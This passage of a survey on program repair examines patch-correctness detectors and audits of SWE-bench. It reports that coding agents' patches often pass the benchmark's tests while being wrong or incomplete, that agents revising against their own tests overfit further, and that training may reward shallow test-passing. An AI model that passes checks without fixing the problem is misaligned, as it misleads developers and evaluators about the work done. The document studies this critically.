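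An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from text or code. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention*, describe a detector by Tian and colleagues that gets its embeddings from BERT, a language model trained on ordinary text. A simple classifier, logistic regression, then makes the prediction. The method assumes that correct patches stay closer to the original code than overfitting ones do. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which for embeddings u and v is

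cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The value is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction.

Small changes in wording, such as renaming a variable, can change such a model's prediction even when the program behaves the same. *ComPass* tries to prevent this with contrastive learning. It uses 18 rules to rewrite code without changing its meaning, for example by turning one kind of loop into another. It then trains BERT to give similar embeddings to two versions of the same code and dissimilar embeddings to different code. This stage uses 485,106 unlabelled pieces of code and more than a million rewritten versions. *ComPass* then trains BERT and a classifier together on 2,274 labelled patches and rewritten copies of them.

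ComPass classified 88.35% of patches correctly. The table shows results for the other two detectors, and its last column gives the accuracy of a rule that rejects every patch.

| Detector and test set | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches kept | Accuracy | Accuracy of rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODS, patches from 19 repair tools | 620 of 654 | 182 of 248 | 88.9% | 72.5% |
| ODS, projects absent from its training data | 5,808 of 8,299 | 1,398 of 1,725 | 71.9% | 82.8% |
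| Tian and colleagues' method, original test | 85 of 109 | 16 of 30 | 72.7% | 78.4% |

In two of the three rows, rejecting every patch is more accurate than using the detector. When most patches are wrong, accuracy is a poor measure of whether a detector is worth using.

### Balanced datasets and doubtful labels

Researchers often balance their data so that a classifier cannot succeed by always predicting the more common label. Tian and colleagues added 232 developer-written fixes to their collection of generated patches. Ye and colleagues added artificial examples of correct patches to ODS's training data until it had equal numbers of correct and wrong patches. ComPass's test patches were split roughly evenly between correct and wrong, judging by its accuracy, precision (87.50%) and recall (88.69%).

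Repair tools rarely produce such an even mixture. Suppose a detector accepts 80% of correct patches and rejects 80% of wrong ones. If half of all patches are correct, 80% of those it accepts will be correct. If only 83 of 1,988 are correct, a detector with the same accuracy will accept about 66 correct patches and 381 wrong ones, so a developer who relies on it will find that only 15% of the accepted patches are correct.

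The labels can also be misleading. For ODS's main training set, generated tests exposed 8,299 patches as overfitting. Ye and colleagues left out another 7,558 patches that passed those tests, because passing did not prove them correct, and used 2,003 human-written fixes as the correct examples. Since only the overfitting examples came from tools, ODS may partly have learned to tell human patches from generated ones. The test on unseen projects has the same weakness.

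The labels for ODS's other test set, the 902 patches from 19 tools, came from the researchers who built the tools, and the RGT audit had shown that such labels are sometimes wrong.

Labels taken from stored test results can also be wrong. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, examined archived results from the evaluation of RepairLLaMA, a language model trained for program repair. Some of the generated patches were exact copies of the developers' fix, so they should have passed. On the same 51 faults, the archive recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failing, compared with 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. When Nafis reran 80 recorded failures of such copies, 71 gave a clear result, and 68 of those passed. A detector trained on these records would learn some of the test system's mistakes.

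### Nine checkers on 1,988 patches

Yang and colleagues tested whether published detectors still worked on a more complete set of patches. They used PraPR, a repair tool that changes one line at a time in compiled Java programs. PraPR is fast enough to try every patch in its search space, whereas many other tools stop at the first plausible one. For one fault, it found 39 distinct plausible patches, while 21 other tools together had found five.

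PraPR produced 1,988 plausible patches for faults in Defects4J. Two people compared each one with the developers' fix, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 83 correct and 1,905 overfitting. Yang and colleagues then tested nine checkers. Eight of them appear in the table, with two versions of Opad.

| Checker | What it relies on | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches kept |
|---|---|---|---|
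| S3 | Similarity to the original code | 96% | 5% |
| ssFix | Similarity to the original code | 96% | 5% |
| CapGen | Similarity to the original code | 96% | 6% |
| Anti-patterns | Forbidden edits | 19% | 66% |
| Tian and colleagues' method | Embeddings | 74% | 59% |
| ODS | Hand-made features | 82% | 30% |
| Opad with EvoSuite | Crashes on generated tests | 14% | 98% |
| Opad with Randoop | Crashes on generated tests | 18% | 82% |
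| PATCH-SIM | Execution traces | 43% | 70% |

The figures for ODS and PATCH-SIM cover only patches for the older part of Defects4J, and PATCH-SIM could process just ten correct patches. The figures for Tian and colleagues' method exclude patches that were in its training data.

The first three checkers give each patch a score, and Yang and colleagues accepted the 83 patches with the best scores. Four or five of those were correct. A random choice of 83 patches would have included three or four correct ones.

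These checkers failed because many of PraPR's wrong patches barely change the program's text. One patch replaced a condition with `false`, which has the same effect as deleting the whole block under it. Yet ssFix's structural similarity score was more than twice as high for the replacement as for the deletion.

ODS also did poorly on small edits that follow a template. Swapping one method call for another of the same type leaves most of the 202 features ODS uses unchanged. For one fault in a chart-drawing library, PraPR made 103 patches and ODS accepted 23, of which 11 replaced one method call with another.

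Only 6% of the PraPR patches that ODS accepted were correct, compared with 84% in its creators' test on 902 patches. Much of that drop was inevitable because correct patches were far rarer in the PraPR set. But ODS also accepted only 30% of the correct patches, down from 73%, which their rarity alone cannot explain. It even rejected more than 40% of the fixes written by the programs' own developers.

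Opad and PATCH-SIM run the program, so small differences in how the code is written affect them less. Opad still rejected few correct patches but missed most wrong ones. Both tools did worse on the developers' fixes, which often change more of the program. PATCH-SIM rejected 37% of those it could process, and Opad rejected 14% with EvoSuite's tests and 21% with Randoop's.

The ninth checker ranks patches by "naturalness", meaning how predictable a language model finds the code. It adds up −log p for every token (a word or symbol), where p is the probability the model gives that token, and puts the patches with the lowest totals first. For faults with both correct and wrong patches, the first correct patch had an average rank of 4.1, out of an average of 9.6 patches. With the three similarity checkers, its average rank was between 6.3 and 7.2.

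### Reading patches in random order

Petke, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *The Patch Overfitting Problem in Automated Program Repair*, questioned whether developers need a detector at all. They ran ten repair tools on Defects4J under the same conditions. Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, report that after three hours at least one tool had patched each of 155 faults. With duplicates removed, the median number of patches per tool for each fault was 2, and the mean was 6.71. Reading so few patches may be quicker and more accurate for a developer than relying on a detector that makes many mistakes.

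Petke and colleagues therefore proposed random selection as a baseline. Suppose a fault has N distinct plausible patches, K of which are correct, and a developer reads n of them in random order. The chance of seeing at least one correct patch is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all n patches are wrong.

If two of six patches are correct, a reviewer who reads two at random has a 60% chance of finding a correct one, because six of the 15 possible pairs contain only wrong patches (1 − 6/15). Reading a third raises the chance to 80%, because four of the 20 possible sets of three contain only wrong patches (1 − 4/20). Reading a fourth raises it to 93%, and reading a fifth makes it certain.

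If N patches, K of them correct, are put in random order, the first correct one comes at position (N + 1)/(K + 1) on average. Yang and colleagues ranked an average of 9.6 patches per fault, with at least one correct patch for each, so random order would put the first correct patch at position 5.3 or earlier on average. The three similarity checkers put it later than that, and ranking by naturalness put it earlier.

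The formula assumes that a correct patch exists and that a developer recognises it on reading it. Random reading is also less attractive when a tool produces many patches, as Long and Rinard's tools did when they searched for 12 hours. The mean of 6.71 is higher than the median because a minority of faults had far more patches. One fault in the collection that Williams and colleagues used had 100 plausible patches, of which three were correct. A developer would have to read 63 of them at random for a 95% chance of finding a correct one.

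### Six detectors on realistic sets of patches

Williams and colleagues compared six detectors with random selection. Martinez, Petke and two others who had worked on the 2024 study took part. They used two datasets, each from tools that had run under equal conditions:

- The "classical" set has 819 patches for 92 faults, from the same ten tools with up to eight hours per fault. Of these patches, 129 are correct.
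- The RepairLLaMA set has 170 patches for 50 faults, 63 of them correct.

One detector, MIPI, crashed on about half of the classical patches, so the team dropped it from the main comparison. For the other five, they counted how many patches a developer would have to read to be sure of finding a correct one, and compared this with how many the developer would have to pick at random for a 95% chance of finding one. The comparison covers the 45 classical faults with at least one correct patch.

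| Detector | What it relies on | Seconds per patch | Faults where random selection did at least as well (of 45) | Same count for faults with both correct and wrong patches (of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy delta | Naturalness | 7 | 32 (71%) | 16 (55%) |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | A language model's prediction | 8 | 34 (76%) | 18 (62%) |
| Invalidator | Rules inferred from program runs | 186 | 37 (82%) | 21 (72%) |
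| Tian and colleagues' method | Embeddings | 0.9 | 38 (84%) | 22 (76%) |
| FIXCHECK | Generated tests | 70 | 43 (96%) | 27 (93%) |

Williams and colleagues summarise the fourth column as random selection "outperforming" the detectors in 71% to 96% of cases, but those figures include ties. For 16 of the 45 faults, every plausible patch was correct, so reading one patch at random was enough and no detector could do better. The last column excludes these faults. Random selection still did at least as well as each detector on more than half of the remaining faults.

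The counting rule also puts detectors at a disadvantage, because it assumes that the developer reads every wrong patch the detector accepted before reaching a correct one. For one fault with eight correct patches and 21 wrong ones, Invalidator accepted all 21 wrong patches and so scored 22, while random selection needed eight readings. If Invalidator also accepted all eight correct patches, it filtered out nothing, and going through its accepted patches in random order would also have taken eight readings.

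That objection doesn't address the main problem with the two learned detectors, which was that they rejected correct patches. LLM4PatchCorrect rejected every correct patch for 21 of the 45 faults, and Tian and colleagues' method did so for 29. A developer who trusted either one would have found no repair for those faults.

The detectors sometimes saved a lot of work. For a fault with one correct patch and 47 wrong ones, Invalidator accepted only the correct patch, while random selection needed 46 readings. Faults like this affect the mean, which across all 45 faults was 8.5 readings for entropy delta and 8.6 for Invalidator, slightly below the 9.0 for random selection. The other three detectors averaged between 10.4 and 11.3.

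Limiting the repair tools to one hour did not change the pattern. Under that limit, random selection did at least as well as the detectors on 64% to 97% of the 39 faults that had a correct patch.

### Different errors, and guessing without looking

The detectors that run the program tended to accept wrong patches, while the learned ones tended to reject correct ones. On the classical patches, Invalidator, which runs the program, kept 92% of the correct patches and rejected 35% of the wrong ones. LLM4PatchCorrect, a learned detector, kept 45% and rejected 87%. Together, FIXCHECK and Invalidator recognised 51 correct patches that both learned detectors rejected, and the learned detectors caught 127 wrong patches that the other two missed. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches but did not test this.

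Entropy delta's results changed most between the two datasets. It rejected 49% of the wrong patches in the classical set but only 23% of RepairLLaMA's, while keeping 79% of RepairLLaMA's correct patches. A likely reason is that language models tend to write natural-looking code even when the patch is wrong. If so, naturalness will become less useful for detecting errors as language models write more of the patches.

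Invalidator's results may be too favourable. *Invalidator* (Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that infers rules from a program's behaviour, such as "this counter always goes up by exactly one", and compares the patched program's rules with those of the original program and the developers' fixed version. Williams and colleagues say they excluded detectors that need the developers' fix, but Invalidator as published needs it. If they supplied the fix, the tool had information that no developer has before the fault is repaired. In Le-Cong and colleagues' own test on 885 patches, Invalidator caught 79% of the overfitting ones, more than twice the share it caught in the classical set.

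Random selection measures reading effort. Williams and colleagues added a second baseline to measure classification, a guesser that never looks at the patch and calls it overfitting with probability p. If a share π of the patches is correct, the expected results are:

| | Guesser accepts | Guesser rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | (1 − p)π | pπ |
| Wrong patches | (1 − p)(1 − π) | p(1 − π) |

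A guesser that rejects patches at random with probability p has an expected accuracy of (1 − p)π + p(1 − π), where π is the share of patches that are correct. About 16% of the classical patches were correct, so a guesser that rejects everything (p = 1) is 84% accurate. The most accurate of the five detectors, LLM4PatchCorrect, reached 80%. But for any p below 1, only about 16% of the patches the guesser accepts are correct on average, compared with 40% for LLM4PatchCorrect and 21% for Invalidator.

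Williams and colleagues put most weight on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. Its numerator is

(correct accepted × wrong rejected) − (wrong accepted × correct rejected).

For the guesser, both products equal p(1 − p)π(1 − π), so the result is zero for any p. On the classical patches, LLM4PatchCorrect scored 0.30, Invalidator 0.21 and FIXCHECK 0.13, and the other two were close to zero. The predictions of these three contained some information about correctness, though they seldom reduced how much a developer had to read. On RepairLLaMA's patches, no detector was clearly better than guessing.

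### The case for detectors

Detector builders reasonably argue that detectors should be judged on more than reading effort. ComPass's developers intend it as a filter to run before checks that need more computation, which could save computing time. Ye and colleagues point out that ODS took 13 seconds per patch and PATCH-SIM about 30 minutes. They also tested ODS on the patches of each of 19 repair tools after training it on patches from the other 18. For 18 of the 19 tools, the patches that ODS accepted were more likely to be correct than the full set. On average, the share of correct patches rose from 30% to 59%. The exception was DynaMoth, whose only correct patch ODS rejected.

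The comparison of reading effort also leaves out 47 of the 92 classical faults, for which the tools produced no correct patch. For these faults, a developer reading in random order would have to check every patch to learn that none was correct, while a good detector could reject them all at once. This would help only if developers could trust the detector when it rejects every patch, and the two learned detectors often rejected every patch even when a correct one was present.

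Recent work uses language models as judges. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model drafts a list of criteria for each fault, an expert corrects the list once, and the model applies it to every patch for that fault. On 115 patches, the judge accepted 93% of the valid ones, and 94% of those it rejected were invalid. Its agreement with human raters was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). On the 70% of patches where the raters agreed with each other, kappa rose to 0.75.

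These results look much better than those of the older detectors, but the judge had an expert's help with each fault. That help is worth the effort when researchers evaluate many patches for the same fault. A developer with only two patches to check might take as long to correct the criteria as to read the patches.

Other judges work without this step. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, cites a system that predicts whether a patch would pass unseen tests, without running those tests. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a repair agent whose judge discards patches that an engineer would probably find unacceptable. To test the judge, its developers asked engineers to label 244 patches. Acceptability is a broader standard than correctness, since engineers may reject a working patch for its style or for using an outdated library.

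Models also choose among patches that other models have written. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), several systems for resolving real software issues generate multiple patches and have a model vote on them, rank them or pick one. A system's overall score does not show how much this step contributed, because measuring its contribution requires comparing the model's choice with a random choice from the same patches.

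The 2026 benchmark provides little evidence about how well current models would judge patches. LLM4PatchCorrect, the only detector in it that prompts a language model for a verdict, used StarCoder-7B, a small model by 2026 standards.

### What would show practical value

A convincing test would use all the patches a tool produces in a fixed time, including those for faults it never repairs correctly. Developers would read the accepted patches in random order, for both the detector and the baseline. The test would also report how often the detector rejects every correct patch for a fault, since an average can hide this.

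Tests of a detector should include projects and repair tools absent from its training data. Nafis trained a program to choose one patch per fault based on which models had produced each patch and how highly they ranked it. The program beat all 16 alternatives on Defects4J, but on two other benchmarks it lost to a simple rule that picks the patch produced by the most models.

In the RepairLLaMA set, 79 patches were labelled "overfitting" without review, because once someone had found a correct patch for a fault, the remaining patches received that label automatically. Nafis calculated the smallest and largest possible difference between each pair of detectors, given that each unreviewed patch could be correct or wrong. The range included zero for all ten pairs, so the data cannot show which detector is better. Random selection still did at least as well as every detector on at least 85.7%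 of the faults with a correct patch, whatever the missing labels were.

More testing cannot always fill such gaps. If two methods tie when every unreviewed patch counts as wrong, further tests cannot separate them, because tests can only show that a patch is wrong. In one such case, Nafis ran tests for 34.7 hours of computing time without settling the comparison. A 0.8-hour rerun of copies of the developers' fix settled it by showing that some patches recorded as failures were correct.

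The most direct evidence would come from giving working developers the same faults and patches with and without a detector, then measuring how long they take to find a repair and how often they accept a wrong one. Williams and colleagues cite a survey in which about a fifth of software engineers were willing to review up to ten patches per fault. For the rest, even a modest reduction in reading might determine whether they use a repair tool.

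## Coding agents whose patches pass the benchmark tests and are wrong, 2023 to 2026

The repair tools described so far start from a failing test, but a coding agent usually starts from an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request. The agent has to work out from the text what the program should do, find the relevant code among thousands of files, and decide when the work is finished. Most issues come without a test, so agents often write their own.

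On SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, the tests that decide the score stay hidden until the patch is finished, like the held-out tests in Smith and colleagues' study. Unlike GenProg, an agent that never sees the tests cannot keep trying patches until a wrong one passes. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, therefore caution that conclusions about the older tools may not apply to SWE-bench. But a patch still overfits if it passes the hidden tests only because they cover just the part of the issue that the model got right.

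### How SWE-bench judges a patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from 12 popular Python projects. They began with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes, and kept those that the developers had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

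For each task, the model receives the issue and the whole codebase as it was before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. The reference patch changes only 33 lines on average. SWE-bench applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the original code and pass with the reference patch. They check whether the patch resolves the issue. About 60% of tasks have only one.
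- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both before and after the reference patch. They check that existing features still work. The median task has 51 tests of this kind.

A patch resolves the task only if it passes every test in both groups. Many studies use one of two smaller sets. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks, mostly bug fixes. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024, after 93 developers checked for unclear issues and unsuitable tests.

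Scores have risen quickly. In 2023, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the full benchmark. By the end of 2025, the leading agent resolved 78.8% of Verified.

The hidden patches and tests in Verified may not be fully held out from the models. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite parts of the issue texts but no access to the code. Each model recalled specific details of the patch or the tests for more than 18% of the tasks.

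### How Agentless chooses among patches

Agentless is a system that follows a fixed procedure instead of letting the model decide what to do next. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, describe the steps:

1. A language model reads the issue and a list of the project's files, and picks the files most likely to need changes. A text search adds other files with similar content.
2. The model narrows these down to classes and functions, and then to specific places to edit.
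3. It writes several candidate patches for those places.
4. It also writes several tests meant to reproduce the problem. Agentless runs them on the original code and keeps the one that does this best.
5. Agentless ranks the patches by their results on this reproduction test and on the project's existing tests, and submits the top one.

Agentless is a form of generate-and-validate repair in which a language model writes the candidate patches. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, it resolved 96 of the 300 tasks in Lite, at $0.70 per task. Variants remain in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes one that settles ties by choosing the patch the model produced most often.

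Step 5 again depends on tests, but the model has now written one of them. If that test reflects a misreading of the issue, Agentless will favor patches that share the misreading. The model may also have to guess at what the issue leaves out. Xia and colleagues read all 300 issues in Lite and found that 10% lacked information needed for a solution.

### Patches that behave differently from the reference

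SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break a feature tested in another file and still count as a success. Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, using 877 passing patches from three leading agents of the time: CodeStory, Learn-by-interact, and OpenHands running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024).

When they ran all of the developers' test files, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passed. This count excludes coding-style tests and tests with inconsistent results. One of the 68 patches changed how Django, a framework for building websites, encoded session data in an older format. The result appeared to be incompatible with the existing function for decoding that format.

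Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to find errors that no existing test covers. It identifies functions that lead to the changed code and shows them to GPT-4o mini (July 2024) with the generated patch and the reference patch. The model then writes tests that should pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on both versions to exclude unstable results.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Of these, 215 had passed all the developers' tests. On a subset of 133 patches, PatchDiff found differences for 56, while two general-purpose test generators found none.

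A difference is not necessarily an error, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Of the 22 incorrect patches, 11 caused regressions and 6 were incomplete fixes. Another 3 made unnecessary changes that altered the program's behaviour, and 2 contained plain coding errors.

One regression closely resembles the libtiff patches that removed an overflow check. SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, refuses to create points with imaginary coordinates. When users turned off automatic evaluation, its check for imaginary coordinates wrongly rejected ordinary points too. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which stopped the wrong rejections but also let imaginary coordinates through. The reference patch corrected the check's condition instead.

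Most of the 51 undecided patches were undecided because the issues were incomplete. In one case, users of the plotting library Matplotlib could not save certain figures to a file. CodeStory's patch discarded the figure's link to its drawing window, and the link stayed empty after loading, whereas it still worked with the reference patch. The issue did not specify which behaviour users needed.

Wang and colleagues also compared what the two patches in each pair did. In 36 of the 77 cases, both patches made the same change in different ways, and in 16 they had no change in common. In 21 cases the agent's patch did something extra, and in 4 it left something out. Faulty extra changes accounted for 8 of the 22 incorrect patches.

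This suggests that the agents overreached more often than they underreached, but the comparison is with the reference patch, not the request. In 13 of the 21 cases, the extra code handled additional situations, such as unusual inputs, and a maintainer might welcome it.

### What the 11% estimate assumes

From these results, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the passing patches were incorrect, which would inflate the agents' scores by 6.4 percentage points on average. In the sample, 22 of 77 patches were incorrect, and at that rate about 74 of the 260 patches that PatchDiff flagged would be. Another 23 patches failed the developers' tests but were not among the 260. Adding them gives 97 of the 877 passing patches, or about 11%.

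This assumes that the 77 patches were typical of the 260. Wang and colleagues give a margin of error of 9.4 percentage points for the sample, which would put the overall figure between about 8% and 14%.

It matters more that the estimate counts none of the 51 undecided patches as incorrect. If all of them were incorrect, the same calculation would give about 31%. The estimate also treats a patch as correct if it passed the developers' tests and PatchDiff found no difference, although a small model's tests could easily have missed a difference. The 11% is therefore closer to a lower limit than to a best guess.

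### Misread logs and missing tests

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined patches from 44 agents on the Lite leaderboard and 45 on the Verified leaderboard as of December 2024. Many of the agents ran on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper found two separate reasons why wrong patches had passed.

The first reason was a fault in SWE-bench's log reader, which extracts test results from a text log and often misidentified the tests. In one Django task, the entry for a test spanned two lines, and the reader recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. Such errors affected the test lists of more than half the tasks in each set. A corrected reader exposed 64 wrong patches for Lite and 79 for Verified that SWE-bench had recorded as passing. The faulty scripts in GenProg's evaluation were the same kind of problem.

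The second reason was missing tests. Yu, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o (August 2024) write new tests and ran them on both the generated and the reference patches. Two of the researchers reviewed each discrepancy. They concluded that 23 tasks in Lite and 26 in Verified had inadequate tests. Of the patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks, 170 of 599 in Lite (28.4%) and 92 of 584 in Verified (15.7%) failed the new ones.

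In one of these tasks, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing data. The original test used data with missing values in both x and y. A patch by an IBM agent removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. The patch passed the test but failed when only x had a missing value.

The percentages cover only tasks the team had already found to have weak tests, so they don't give the error rate for the whole benchmark. Both problems affected some patches. In total, Yu, Zhu and colleagues identified 176 wrong patches in Lite and 169 in Verified. The corrections lowered the top score on Verified from 55.0% to 53.6% and turned first and second place into a tie.

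### Stronger tests and 11,041 passing patches

A later project found far more wrong patches. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, collected the passing patches of the top 30 agents on Verified as of December 31, 2025. These included agents running on Doubao-Seed-Code, Gemini 3 Pro Preview (November 2025) and Claude 4 Sonnet. The team strengthened the tests for each task in four steps, using GPT-5:

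1. GPT-5 writes tests based on the issue, the reference patch and the original tests. It then loosens any that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message.
2. A program analysis finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, within the same function or class. GPT-5 writes tests for any of these lines that no test has run.
3. GPT-5 alters the reference patch to produce mutants, which are subtly different versions that still pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the reference patch.
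4. If the new tests reject an equivalent mutant, GPT-5 loosens them. If they accept a mutant that is not equivalent, GPT-5 writes another test to reject it.

The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%). The best agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The UTBoost tests rejected only 105 of the same patches. An audit can find only the errors its tests cover, so a low count may reflect weak tests rather than correct patches.

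Most of the improvement came from the mutants. The tests from step 1 rejected at least one passing patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Covering more lines in step 2 raised that number only to 198, and adding the mutants raised it to 251. High test coverage had not stopped GenProg's deletions in PHP either.

Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes a case in which an existing test checked something slightly different from the request. Programs often hold text back before displaying it, and a "flush" command makes them display it immediately. In Django, the flush command had no effect on one kind of output. Qwen3-Coder-30B left the command broken and added a flush after every write. The patch passed because the official test wrote text, called flush, wrote more text, and checked only whether a flush had happened at some point. The patch was an incomplete fix, and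 it was also a regression because it broke outputs that support writing but not flushing. Another model, Devstral Small 2, repaired the command itself.

### What the rejected patches got wrong

Two of the researchers examined 100 patches that the SWE-ABS tests had rejected. They attributed 47 of the rejections to wrong logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others. Another 7 patches handled a type of data wrongly, 6 failed at the limits of a valid range, 1 had an off-by-one error, and 4 had other errors.

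In Wang and colleagues' sample, by contrast, regressions were almost twice as common as incomplete fixes. The methods may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues ran every test file in the project, while the SWE-ABS analysis covers only the function or class that the reference patch changed and is therefore less likely to find damage elsewhere.

Yu, Cao and colleagues suggest that agents produce shallow solutions because their training rewards them for passing tests. This is plausible, but the experiment did not compare models with different training.

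The 2,184 patches may not all have been wrong. The team's manual review found 53 tasks whose new tests still required details specific to the reference patch. The team corrected those tests and kept the tasks in the total. Without the 53 tasks, the strengthened tests rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2%.

Some of the remaining rejections depend on how one reads the request. In one task, the developers wanted Django to pass a database password to another program in a new way. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but 25 generated patches do not. Those patches passed the original test, which used a text password, but failed the new one, which used other types, such as whole numbers. Yu, Cao and colleagues count them as wrong because the new mechanism accepts only text. But the request as they present it does not mention other types, and Wang and colleagues might have put such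 patches in their undecided group.

The table compares the audits of Verified. A flag means something different in each row.

| Audit | Passing patches examined | Patches flagged | What a flag means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, all developers' tests | 877 from 3 agents | 68 (7.8%) | Fails an existing test that the reference patch passes |
| Wang and colleagues, PatchDiff | The same 877 | 260 (29.6%) | Behaves differently from the reference patch |
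| Yu, Zhu and colleagues, new tests | 584, for 26 tasks with weak tests | 92 (15.7%) | Fails a new test that people have reviewed |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 from 30 agents | 2,184 (19.8%) | Fails a strengthened test |

Wu and colleagues decline to combine such figures into one error rate because each comes from a different set of patches and a different procedure. The figures do show that wrong patches regularly pass the tests, including wrong patches from the best agents at the end of 2025. They don't show whether agents improved between 2024 and 2025, because the tests became stronger over the same period.

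SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, has harder tasks (the best agent scored only 45.9%) but no better tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues also strengthened the tests for 150 of its tasks, and scores on those tasks fell by 16.5 percentage points on average, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

### Overfitting to self-written tests

In practice, an agent has no hidden tests to check its patch against, so it may rely on tests it wrote itself. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such tests can be trusted, using 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two models, GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). With each model, Agentless produced a patch for every task, and a separate system, e-Otter++, wrote a test from the issue.

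With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 such patches (33.0%) failed.

The researchers then gave the models up to 15 rounds to revise any patch that did not pass its generated test. The models could change the patch, the test or both, but in most successful revisions they changed only the patch. The share of passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose for both models.

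| Model | Before revision | After revision | Newly passing patches that failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 of 229 (21.8%) | 64 of 251 (25.5%) | 14 of 22 |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 176 (33.0%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) | 13 of 22 |

After revision, 22 more of Claude's patches passed the generated tests, but the net gain was only five resolved tasks. Eight of the 22 passed the hidden tests, but one of those had already passed them before the revision, and two other patches got worse.

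One revision concerned how Django displays data stored in JSON, a common text format. The generated test used a single simple example, which the revised patch handled correctly. But the patch showed a blank placeholder for data that cannot be written as JSON, and the hidden test passed only if Django showed such data in another form. The issue text that Ahmed and colleagues quote does not mention this case, so the failure may partly reflect an incomplete request. Hidden tests can also reject valid patches, which would make the failure rates too high.

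Hiding the test's contents from the model did not solve the problem. When Claude learned only whether its patch had passed, 13 of its 18 newly passing patches failed the hidden tests. When the researchers also withheld other diagnostic information, 8 of 14 failed. These samples are too small to establish which arrangement is best.

Ahmed and colleagues also let the models revise their patches against the real fail-to-pass tests, which is close to the situation of the older repair tools. Of the patches that passed, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke existing features. This shows that a good reproduction test does not prevent regressions.

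### When the patch and the test share a mistake

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model's own tests can mislead it. Suppose a program fails only when it receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this may write a patch that handles only non-empty lists, then test it with a non-empty list. The test passes because the patch and the test share the same mistake. More tests may not help if the agent keeps overlooking the empty list.

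Their system gives the two jobs to separate agents. One writes a test without seeing any patch. The other may revise the patch up to five times in response to the results, but cannot change the test. Tao and colleagues tried this on Verified with Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, as the repair agent:

- Without any generated tests, it resolved 61.2% of the tasks.
- With tests written by another copy of the same model, it resolved 57.3%.
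- With tests written by GPT-5.6-sol, a stronger model, it resolved 65.3%.

Separating the agents was not enough, because weak tests led the repair agent to break correct patches. Only 22.2% of the Qwen model's tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' fixed version. Training raised this to 62.2%. With separate training for test writing and repair, the combined system resolved 72.6% of the tasks. Most of that gain came from training the repair agent, which resolved 68.3% without generated tests.

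### Generated tests as judges of many patches

A test that fails on the faulty program and passes with the reference patch could still pass other patches that are incorrect, or fail ones that are correct. In October 2026, Lu, Wang and colleagues examined this in *SWEPatchTest*, using 619 tasks in ten programming languages and 82,579 patches written by coding agents. They counted a patch as correct if it passed the official tests, which gave 27,749 correct patches and 54,830 incorrect ones. To make these labels more reliable, they first removed tasks whose official tests seemed too weak or too closely tied to the reference patch.

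Twelve agents then wrote tests for each task. The table shows four of the agents, and its last column gives the share of tasks on which an agent's tests reproduced the fault, passed with the reference patch, accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one.

| Model writing the tests | Reproduced the fault and accepted the reference patch | Correct patches accepted | Incorrect patches rejected | No mistakes on the task |
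|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 50.2% | 88.6% | 9.2% |
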